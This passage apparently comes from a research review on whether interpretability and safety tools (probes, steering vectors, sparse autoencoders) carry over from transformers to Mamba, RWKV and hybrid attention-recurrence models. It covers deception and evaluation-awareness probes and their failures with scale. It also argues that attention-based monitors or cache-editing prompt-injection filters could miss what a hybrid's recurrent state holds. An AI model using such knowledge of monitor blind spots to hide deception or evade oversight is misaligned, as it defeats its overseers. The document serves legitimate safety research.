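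The disagreement is mostly about which tools safety work needs. The selection objection matters little if probes with good labels are enough. But if safety work needs a detailed account of how a model reaches its decisions, most of the successful experiments tested the wrong tools.

### Do these tools work reliably in transformers?

A tool that is unreliable in transformers is of little use in Mamba, even if it transfers well. This is a serious problem for steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

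*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about steering faded as researchers found that its success varies between concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector can fail silently. No error appears when the vector stops working on a new kind of input.

Part of the reason seems to be geometric. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well the differences between individual pairs of examples agree with the steering vector, which is their average:

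agreement = mean of cos(d(i), v)

Here d(i) is the difference for pair i and v is the steering vector. If all the differences point the same way, the agreement is 1. If half point north and half point east, with equal lengths, the vector points north-east, which matches none of the examples, and the agreement is about 0.71. Across datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer cases where steering pushed the model the wrong way. Variation in the lengths of the d(i) mattered much less.

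*Signatures of Steerability* reports a similar pattern across model families. Steering works better when the two sets of activations are further apart relative to their spread, even after controlling for the main confounders.

Sparse autoencoders also have a weak record. On AxBench, a steering benchmark introduced in an earlier study, simple baselines beat them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies to that study and shows that sparse autoencoders steer much better when researchers label the dictionary entries using labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions. Even then, they aren't fully competitive with writing the request in the prompt. The comparison is even less favourable to them on durability, because prompting doesn't require a residual stream, attention or access to the model's activations, and will work on any architecture that can follow written instructions.

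*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions whose dictionaries stay close to their random starting point. When the researchers replaced the model's real activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction, the nearly random version damaged the model's predictions about as little as the trained one, and sometimes less. In a test that used the five best dictionary entries to detect a property, baselines with part of the autoencoder frozen scored only 3% to 8% below the fully trained autoencoders.

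A good reconstruction score on Mamba would therefore show very little by itself. It might mean that the autoencoder had found the model's real features, or only that a large dictionary can approximate almost anything. Young's results have a similar weakness. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, the proportions of the main kinds of entry stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of the individual entries closely matched earlier ones. The replacement test avoids part of this problem because it checks what an entry does inside the model.

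Probes have a better record, although detectors that work on instructed lies can do much worse on lies that come from training.

When a method is unreliable in transformers, its failures on recurrent models are also harder to interpret. For example, the sycophancy vector barely worked in either architecture, perhaps because the training questions produce activation differences that point in different directions. Measuring how closely these differences align in Mamba and BTLM, using the same questions, would show whether Mamba's weaker response to steering is related to recurrence.

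## How much can so few and such small models show?

None of the main studies covers a purely recurrent model much larger than 7 billion parameters. Some of the studies on hybrids go a lot further:

| Study | Purely recurrent models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba 130M | None |
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba 370M | None |
| Young | Mamba-2 370M, DeltaNet 1.3B, RWKV-7 1.5B | Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4B and 27B |
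| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Mamba 1.4B, RWKV-6 1.6B | None |
| Wang and Reid | Three generations of Mamba, 1.5B to 2.8B | None |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Mamba 2.8B | None |
| Paulo and colleagues | Mamba 790M to 2.8B, RWKV 1.5B to 7B | None |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mamba family 130M to 7B, RWKV-6 7B | Zamba2 7B |
| Cooney and colleagues | None | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, 27B |
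| Hollinsworth and colleagues | None | Qwen3.5 up to 397B, Nemotron-3 |

The largest hybrid here has about 57 times as many parameters as the largest purely recurrent model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open transformer from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Total parameter counts exaggerate these differences somewhat, because many of the biggest models are mixtures of experts. The hybrid Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

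Small size causes three problems. A small model may lack the behaviour of interest, an interpretability tool may work better or worse in a larger model, and the difference between architectures may change with size.

### Is the behaviour there to find?

A model has to plan ahead to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly. The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave such sentences to Qwen3 transformers of five sizes. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

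The researchers then looked for active features in the models that represent the later word. The smallest models seldom had any, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many. Switching these features off reduced accuracy on the "an" sentences, and amplifying them fivefold helped the models on sentences they had got wrong. Testing the same tool only on the smallest model would have turned up almost nothing and wouldn't have shown whether the tool works.

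Deception may also be hard to study in small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance in transformers with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason. The result at 1.5 billion could mean that the probes failed or that the models had no clear representation of deception.

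A high probe score in a small model can also mislead. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Gemma 3 transformers to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly even at 1 billion parameters. But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. At 4 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on the other "deceptive" cases, so it was probably detecting the instruction to lie, which is easier for a small model to represent than a lie.

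A model may lack a behaviour for reasons other than its size. Codestral Mamba has 7 billion parameters, but its developers' training left it with little refusal to amplify. The near-zero effect of sycophancy steering at 3 billion parameters is ambiguous for similar reasons.

### Do tools get better or worse with size?

Researchers have measured this mostly in transformers, and their results conflict. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became less effective in larger models. They fitted a curve to the peak effect y in models with x billion parameters:

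y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Only those three sizes were tested, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through any three points, so a good fit is no evidence for this particular formula.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports the opposite trend in Pythia transformers. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of concepts that steering could change rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. The paper's method for predicting which concepts will respond also worked better in the largest model, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results, compared with 0.42 in the smallest. A study of the smallest model alone would therefore have underestimated how useful the method is.

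Trends in either direction can arise because the same multiplier doesn't mean the same steering strength in every model, the problem that also affected the comparison of Mamba with BTLM. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the steering vector d ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual-stream vector h across the Qwen3 transformers, with no clear relation to size. They therefore scaled each edit to the length of h:

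h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

With c = 0.1, the edit always moves the activation by 10% of the activation's length. The layer and strength were also chosen on one set of concepts, and the effect was measured on another. With the usual unscaled vectors, steering seemed to improve steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With this method, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

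Size may still make a difference. The steering effect was measured as the change in the log-probability of the target concept relative to a control. It rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that interval allows anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. For comparison, the effect at 32 billion parameters was 4.9. Steering did have a clear effect in all five larger models tested, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

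Probes can look equally good at every size until the test gets harder. Kumar's deception probes scored at least 0.998 in all four Gemma 3 models. When the models had to answer in styles such as pirate speech or slang, the average AUROC changed to:

| Model size | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC under eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the scores on the other four rose to 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion. Kumar concludes that the decline in larger models came entirely from narrow training data. That seems too strong, because the second experiment also used a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe trained at the new layer without the extra data scored 0.921 on those four styles, up from 0.485 at the old layer, so most of the improvement in that model came with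 the change of layer.

The evidence on evaluation awareness is also inconsistent. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal probes detect grows steadily stronger with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and did not find this pattern. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes.

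The best layer for the probe also moved from near the end of the network in most of the smaller models to near the start in the largest Qwen models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly. But in the 14-billion-parameter model the best layer was the first, and Manek recorded activations as they entered each layer, so the probe had only individual tokens to work with, without any context. It may have picked up vocabulary that is common in tests.

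Sparse autoencoders also complicate comparisons between model sizes, because their quality can change with the size of the model. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work in which larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests how well related dictionaries can steer small Qwen3 models towards a chosen rhyme. In the 0.6-billion model, replacing one dictionary entry with a better match for the target word raised the measured effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The paper found no steady trend with size, and warns that differences in dictionary training could distort comparisons between sizes.

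There is much less evidence for recurrent models. Bosco and Srinivasan trained harm probes on the gates of five Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.99. This is encouraging for detecting harmful prompts, which is an easy task. WriteSAE, by contrast, worked in a hybrid model with 0.8 billion parameters but failed in one with 4 billion.

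Researchers can now run many of these tests on bigger models without building the tools themselves. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for Gemma 3 transformers with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 35 billion. Neither covers a purely recurrent model.

### Does the gap between architectures change with size?

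Suppose a probe scores 0.02 higher on a transformer than on a recurrent model when both have 3 billion parameters. A simple way to describe the gap at another size, N billion, is:

gap(N) = 0.02 + d · log₂(N/3)

Here d is the change in the gap each time model size doubles. If d is 0, the gap is still 0.02 at 397 billion parameters. If d is 0.02, the gap grows to about 0.16, which could turn a good detector into a poor one. The comparison at 3 billion parameters fits both values of d equally well, however many prompts the researchers use.

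The existing studies can't estimate d. The pairs trained on the same text (Mamba with BTLM, and Mamba with Pythia) have about 3 billion parameters or fewer. RWKV and Llama 2, at 7 billion, differ in training as well as architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan's harm probes scored close to 1.00 on several architectures at about 7 billion parameters, so they could hardly reveal a gap between them.

One more pair would not be enough either. Wu and colleagues note that the sizes within a model family are separate training runs, which may differ in data and training method as well as size. Those differences, rather than size, could cause a change in the gap between two sizes.

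Wang and Reid found words in Mamba's recurrent state that a lens on the residual stream mostly missed. This gap could grow if larger recurrent models make more use of their state, because tools that read only the residual stream would then miss more. But larger models might also represent concepts more clearly in both places, which would shrink the gap.

### What do four successes show?

Suppose a tool has worked on Mamba, Mamba-2, RWKV and one hybrid, and has never failed. Let p be the share of all architectures on which it would fail. If the four were independent random draws, the chance of four successes would be (1 − p)⁴. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is:

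p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

A tool that fails on 53% of architectures would still pass four tests in a row about one time in twenty, so four successes show only that the failure rate is below 53%, with 95% confidence. Ten successes in a row lower that bound to 26%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 10%. Many tools don't have a perfect record, and with one failure in four tests the bound is 75%.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the architectures are not independent. Mamba and Mamba-2 have the same designers. RWKV comes from another group, but Young places RWKV-7 and Mamba-2 among many models that add a simple, low-rank update to their memory at each token, an idea that goes back to 1992. All four architectures also have a residual stream. If probes work on them because of the residual stream, the four successes are closer to one test of that explanation than to four.

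A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If the results of n tests have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent tests:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With n = 4 and r = 0.5, the four tests are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 53% to about 85%. Nobody knows the real value of r, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Bosco and Srinivasan also could not repeat some of their results on a second model, because they could find only one safety-trained release each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

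The calculation is also valid only if future architectures come from the same population as those sampled. They may not, because developers choose designs for speed, cost and performance, and the designs they choose may not closely resemble any of today's models.

The next architecture could also suit existing interpretability tools better than Mamba does. *SparseEngine* (2026), which describes software for running language models, lists Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 as hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet. If leading developers keep choosing such hybrids, the next architecture will have more in common with a transformer than Mamba does, and how often the tools fail across all conceivable architectures will matter less.

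Counting successes is therefore a weaker argument for durability than knowing which property a tool depends on.

### What are small models good for?

Small models are well suited to finding out what a tool depends on, because researchers can train them from scratch and change one thing at a time. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning, does this with a 1.6-million-parameter transformer to rule out anything learned from earlier training. Arora and colleagues did the same across architectures. This let them trace a difference in mechanism to Mamba's convolution, which they could not have done by comparing two finished 7-billion-parameter models.

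Training small models repeatedly also takes relatively little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2,900 times as much compute as a 130-million-parameter one. A team could train 29 architectures at the smaller size from nine random starting points each, 261 models in total, with less than a tenth of the compute needed for the one larger model.

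Repeated runs matter because some differences that look architectural are only random variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features recurred. If a Mamba and a transformer share 30% of their features, researchers need repeated runs to tell whether that is as much overlap as one model has with itself.

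Some findings from small models do carry over to larger ones, at least among transformers. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses simple statistics from one training run to predict which features will recur in another. A classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measurements on a Qwen transformer with 1.5 billion parameters predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

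Experiments on small models can show what causes a difference between architectures, how much it varies between training runs, and which tools are worth testing on larger models. They can't show whether a deception probe would work on a recurrent model with 400 billion parameters, because such a model may deceive in ways that no small model can.

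## What is known about models that mix attention with recurrence?

Several leading open models of 2026 are hybrids, so it already matters in practice whether interpretability tools work on them. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how these models retrieve facts from a prompt. Attention supplies the exact details in every hybrid they have tested, though in most of them the recurrent state affects the language and style of the reply more than attention does. Researchers know much less about how hybrids represent deception, hidden goals or anything else that safety tools are meant to detect.

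### Two ways to build a hybrid

A sequential hybrid alternates between recurrent and attention layers. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, Qwen3.5 9B repeats a group of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and then one attention layer eight times. It therefore has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward network.

A parallel hybrid runs both mechanisms in every block. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, describe Falcon-H1 0.5B, whose 36 blocks each pass the same input through attention and through Mamba-2. Leaving out the feed-forward network, each block computes:

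h(l+1) = h(l) + F_attention(h(l)) + F_recurrent(h(l))

In a sequential hybrid, each layer adds only one of the two terms.

Mixing attention with recurrence can save a lot of memory because only the attention layers need a key-value cache. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a version of Qwen3.8 27B with 48 DeltaNet layers, 16 attention layers and 64 KiB of cache per token. At the model's maximum length of 262,144 tokens, the cache uses 16 GiB. It would use 64 GiB if all 64 layers had the same attention.

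### Which leading models are hybrids?

Moonshot's Kimi K2 was a transformer, but its successor, Kimi K3, is a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall but consistently outperforms the other models tested. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent despite its name, and 24 layers of attention with a compressed cache. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers but replaces the other 24 with sparse attention, which reads at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token.

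Other developers have also combined attention with recurrence. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers a gallery of 101 models, 22 of which have recurrent or closely related layers. All of these except xLSTM 7B also have attention, including Ling 2.6 (1 trillion parameters), Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) and Qwen3.5 (397 billion). The gallery includes models as old as GPT-2 and counts several models from some families, so it is a poor guide to the current share of hybrids.

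Hybrids haven't become standard, though. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 have no recurrent layers. Neither does Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter Meta model added in October to Raschka's architecture gallery (*LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, 2026). Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how many are hybrids.

This makes the gap in evidence about hybrids the most urgent one. Transfer experiments have focused mostly on purely recurrent models, but almost nobody builds those at a large scale. Hybrids are in use now, and K3 is about seven times the size of the largest hybrid in the deception experiments.

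### What happens when researchers remove one component?

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a sentence inside long essays and asked models to find it. They tested RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Jamba-Mini, which has 51 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time. While the models wrote their answers, the researchers kept the attention heads that focused most narrowly on a few tokens and set the output of the others to zero.

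All three models scored zero with no attention heads left. Giving them the text and question twice, a technique meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba needed only a few heads, but the paper is inconsistent about the number. It reports near-perfect retrieval with 5 of the 32 heads in each layer, but one passage puts the collapse at 6 heads and another at 4.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. Removing all the attention heads is a crude test of this, because it also lowered Jamba's score by about 42 points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Its score on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, fell by only 6.6 points, so the model still partly worked, but it may have been too disrupted to use whatever its recurrent state still held.

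A more selective test on the smaller RecurrentGemma is better evidence. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7% when the researchers blocked attention only to the hidden sentence while the model wrote its answer, and rose to 85.7% when they blocked attention to everything else.

Borobia and colleagues removed the recurrent and attention components separately from two very small hybrids and measured perplexity on ordinary text. In Falcon-H1 0.5B, perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without the recurrent path, but only to 17.7 without attention. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, it rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the recurrent layers and to 625 without the attention layers. The Falcon comparison is fairer because every block contains both paths. Qwen has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and removing a layer also removes its feed-forward network.

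Recurrence therefore seems to matter more than attention for predicting ordinary text. The benchmark scores can't confirm this, because removing either component reduced both models to roughly chance accuracy on MMLU.

Removing Qwen's 6 attention layers did more damage than a typical removal of 6 random layers. The study's random-removal control makes attention seem easy to do without, because its average perplexity was 41,154, about 66 times the figure for removing the attention layers. But that average comes from five trials, one of which removed the very first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350. Borobia and colleagues warn that the variance is high.

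### What does each memory carry?

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a hybrid model's memory and left all its layers in place. They ran the model on some context and saved its two memories, the key-value cache and the recurrent state. They then gave it a question with both memories, only the cache, or only the state.

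Their tasks separate recall from behaviour. In one, the context is a small dictionary and the question asks for the value under one key. In another, the context contains an instruction such as "Answer only in French", followed by an ordinary question in English. These are the results for six of their nine hybrids:

| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Dictionary, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only |
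|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89% | 0% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 79% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 99% | 0% | 5% | 61% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 85% | 0% | 25% | 41% |

With both the attention cache and the recurrent state available, all six models scored at least 99% on the dictionary task and at least 92% on the language task. Results for finding an item by its position in a list were similar to those for the dictionary task. On the dictionary and list tasks, Qwen3.5 4B and Falcon-H1 3B kept 64% to 98% of their full accuracy with the cache alone and none with the state alone.

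The cache does contain the language instruction. When asked which language it should use, Qwen3.5 9B with only the cache named the right language in 90% of cases, but answered in English. With only the state, it usually answered in the requested language. Falcon-H1 3B did not show such a clear reversal. The team tested this question with only 20 languages.

An empty memory is an unnatural condition, so the disruption itself could have caused some of these failures. The team's second experiment largely rules this out for the main result, because neither memory was empty. They combined the cache from one context with the state from a second, which had a different dictionary and a different language instruction. Qwen3.5 4B always gave the first context's value in the second context's language, even though the cache held a competing language instruction.

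The division is less clear in the larger Falcon models. The same combination gave the expected value and language in 87% to 89% of cases at 7 billion parameters and about 71% at 34 billion. On a persona task, where the context includes an instruction to talk like a pirate or a wizard, the state alone scored higher than the cache alone in Qwen3.5 4B (49% to 14%), but in Falcon-H1 34B the cache alone scored higher (33% to 18%). Falcon-H1 is the only parallel family in the study, so its design or its training could be the cause.

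A memory test from psychology gives a better idea of what the state holds. The model is given a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" was in it. Using only the state, Qwen3.5 4B answered yes for 98% of words that were in the list, 87% of related words that weren't in the list, and 10% of unrelated words. The state therefore holds enough to recognise a word's general meaning, even though the model can't use it to look up an exact value.

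### Training can change the balance

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, ran a similar comparison on more realistic questions about long documents. They let information pass from the document to the question through attention alone, through the recurrent state alone, or through both:

| Qwen3.5 4B | Both | Attention only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
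| After fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

Before fine-tuning, attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% when it didn't. It also did better on questions that needed one piece of evidence than on those that needed several. The recurrent state therefore seems to contribute more when a model has to combine or infer information, although it can't do much by itself.

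Fine-tuning improved the model almost entirely through attention. Lee and colleagues then added a second training objective that required the model to answer without attention to the document. This improved average accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points in Qwen3.5 4B and 5.2 points in Nemotron-H 4B, and both models made better use of the recurrent state. How a hybrid uses attention and recurrence therefore depends partly on training, so a finding about which memory carries some information may no longer hold after further fine-tuning.

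### Moving a computed key between prompts

Some questions require two lookups. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked "Where is the ball?" has to work out "Alice" before it can find "garden". *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) calls the intermediate name a retrieval key and traces where twelve transformers and hybrids compute and use it.

Their method copies one vector between two stories. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice and the fact on line 14 places her in the office. The second story asks about a pen instead. It places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (now on line 14) and Carol in the hall. The researchers take the residual-stream vector at the last token of the first prompt and copy it into the same layer of the second. The model's answer then depends on what the vector contained:

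| Content of the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The finished answer from the first story | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| The position of the deciding fact, line 14 | Kitchen |

Nothing in the first story points to the hall, so it serves as a baseline. If Δ is the change in an answer's logit after the copy, then:

key effect = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

Subtracting the hall removes any change that affects all the places equally. The names make the example easier to follow, but most of these tests used arbitrary codes and numbers.

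In Nemotron-H 8B, only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. The key effect peaked at 1.13 just before the last of these four, compared with 0.36 for the position. A vector copied from just after that layer promoted the office instead, so the layer had already turned "Alice" into an answer. Attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion across the network. Eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly the full key effect, and holding all of that layer's heads at their original outputs removed it.

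The recurrent layers help carry the key to that point. Kale and colleagues ran the first story once with Alice as the key and once with Bob, and swapped the outputs of selected recurrent layers between the two runs. In all four hybrids they tested this way, part of the lookup switched from Alice to Bob.

In all twelve models in the experiment, a linear probe could still read the key after the layer that converted it, even though the key's effect on the answer had dropped, in some models to zero. A monitor based on such a probe could therefore report that "Alice" was present after the model had stopped using it.

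### Can the recurrent state retrieve facts after all?

Kale and colleagues then looked at the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, where any further lookup has to use the layers' own memory. They ran the story in which Alice is in the garden, but replaced the memory of these late layers with memory from another prompt. One version of that prompt put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped their locations. If the late layers look Alice up in their own memory, the swapped version should make "kitchen" more likely.

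The effect appeared in four of seven hybrid models, multiplying the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. It was largest in Nemotron-H 8B, where it appeared in all 200 stories. When the team moved the facts to different lines, the answer depended mostly on the name rather than the line, so the lookup seems to use the name as its key.

This appears to contradict Afendulev and colleagues, who found no retrieval through the recurrent state. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams score answers differently. Suppose "garden" is 50 times as likely as "kitchen". Multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 leaves "garden" about 19 times as likely, so the model still answers "garden". Kale and colleagues count this as an effect, but a test that counts only exact answers would show no effect. In Kale and colleagues' normal runs, the swap changed the odds but not which place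 was most likely.

The interventions also differed. Afendulev and colleagues removed the whole cache, so attention could read nothing from the context and the later layers received unfamiliar inputs. Kale and colleagues let attention work as usual, so "Alice" was already available when the late layers read their memory, and they replaced that memory with another that the same model had produced. The swap had more influence when they also skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. In Nemotron-H, this raised the share of stories in which the swap put "kitchen" first by 22 percentage points.

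The two results also have no models in common. Afendulev and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1, Kimi Linear, Olmo-Hybrid and Jamba2, while the memory swaps covered Nemotron, Granite and RecurrentGemma models. The type of fact may matter too, since Nemotron-H showed the effect for places but not for numbers. Measuring the change in odds on Qwen3.5 with the same memory swap would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

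The two findings are compatible. A hybrid's recurrent state can influence which fact the model retrieves, but nobody has shown that it can reliably supply an exact fact without attention. Michalak and Abreu's claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval is too strong for hybrids in general. It may be right for RecurrentGemma 9B, which they tested. That is also one of the three models where the memory swap did not influence which fact the model retrieved.

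Architecture alone doesn't predict which hybrids have this second route. RecurrentGemma's state has no keys to look up, which could explain its result. But Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect, while the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned to make it does not. Testing one model from a family therefore doesn't establish how the others use their memory.

### What could safety tools miss?

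A monitor that reads only attention could miss signs that a hybrid is following an instruction or playing a persona. None of these studies tested a safety monitor, so this is an inference. It follows most directly from the language experiments, in which the cache contained the instruction but the recurrent state determined whether the model obeyed it. An attention-based monitor might detect that a prompt asked the model to play a malicious character, but not whether the model was playing it. The inference is weaker for the larger Falcon models, where the cache had more influence.

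A similar problem could affect defences that edit the cache. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction, and a filter deletes the instruction's tokens from the key-value cache after the model has read them. The recurrent state would still reflect the instruction. In the experiment with two contexts, the model usually used the language held in the state even when the cache contained a conflicting instruction, so the filter would probably also need to restore an earlier copy of the state.

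Tools that read the residual stream are less affected by mixing attention with recurrence, because attention layers and recurrent layers both add their output to it. These tools can still miss information that the recurrent state stores for later use.

A tool moved to a hybrid can also fail without raising an error. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public code for hybrids uses a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the input is longer, the code ignores the state. A researcher would then be testing a model with no context, and could easily conclude that the state contains nothing. The team caught this in one model by checking whether restoring the state changed the output. The largest change in any logit was 0 before the fix and 12.1 afterwards.

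Research on hybrids has grown quickly, but most of it concerns retrieval. Refusal in Zamba2 is one of the few safety behaviours that researchers have examined separately in attention and recurrent layers. No published study appears to have swapped the attention and recurrent memories to find which carries deception, a hidden goal or the recognition of a test. Afendulev and colleagues have already run the methods this would need on hybrids with up to 48 billion parameters.

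Some of the newest models also alter the residual stream, the property that gave the best reason to expect tools to last. Ordinarily, the stream adds up all earlier outputs with a weight of 1. Kimi describes a different arrangement in K3, called Attention Residuals, which retrieves earlier representations selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly". In simplified form:

input to layer l = Σ a(l,i) · output(i), summed over earlier outputs i

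The model computes the weights a(l,i) itself. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4 changes the residual path in another way, by making it wider.

Researchers can probably still fit a probe to the vectors in such a model, but steering may be harder to transfer. A vector added to an ordinary residual stream reaches every later layer in full, whereas with variable weights one layer might receive half of it and another a tenth. The right steering strength could then change from one prompt to the next.

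## Could shared training data explain the similarity?

Shared training data could explain part of the similarity between Mamba and transformers, but nobody has measured how much. The cleanest comparisons use models trained on the same text, which makes them good tests of architecture. But future models will probably differ from today's in data as well as architecture.

### Two questions about data

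To test whether a change of architecture alone breaks a tool, researchers need two models with the same training data, such as Mamba and Pythia, both trained on the Pile. But a matched pair can't show whether the tool will work on a future system. For example, a truth probe might rely on a cue common in the Pile, such as the wording reference works use for facts. It could then work equally well on Pythia and Mamba but fail on a model of either architecture trained on other text.

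Harm probes work on both Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba 7B, an unmatched pair from different developers. This is stronger evidence about future models than success on a matched pair would be, because the method worked despite changes in both the architecture and the developer's data. But a matched pair is better for explaining a failure. If the probes had failed on Falcon-Mamba, it would have been unclear whether the architecture or the data was the cause.

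Even unmatched models rarely have independent training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and the hybrid Jamba were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. According to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's large models.

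### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Wang and colleagues, who traced Mamba's version of the induction circuit, also compared what the two architectures represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each of Pythia 160M's 12 layers and each of Mamba 130M's 24. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how active each feature was at each token.

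For each Pythia feature i, they looked for the Mamba feature j whose activity was most closely correlated with it:

match(i) = max over j of corr(p(i), m(j))

Here p(i) and m(j) are the two features' activities across all the tokens. A made-up example with four tokens and two Mamba features shows how this works:

| Feature | "One" | "dog" | "chased" | "dogs" | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
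|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mamba A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Mamba B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.41 |

The Pythia feature has the higher score, 0.82. Mamba A is active on exactly the same words but in different proportions, and this alone keeps the correlation below 1.

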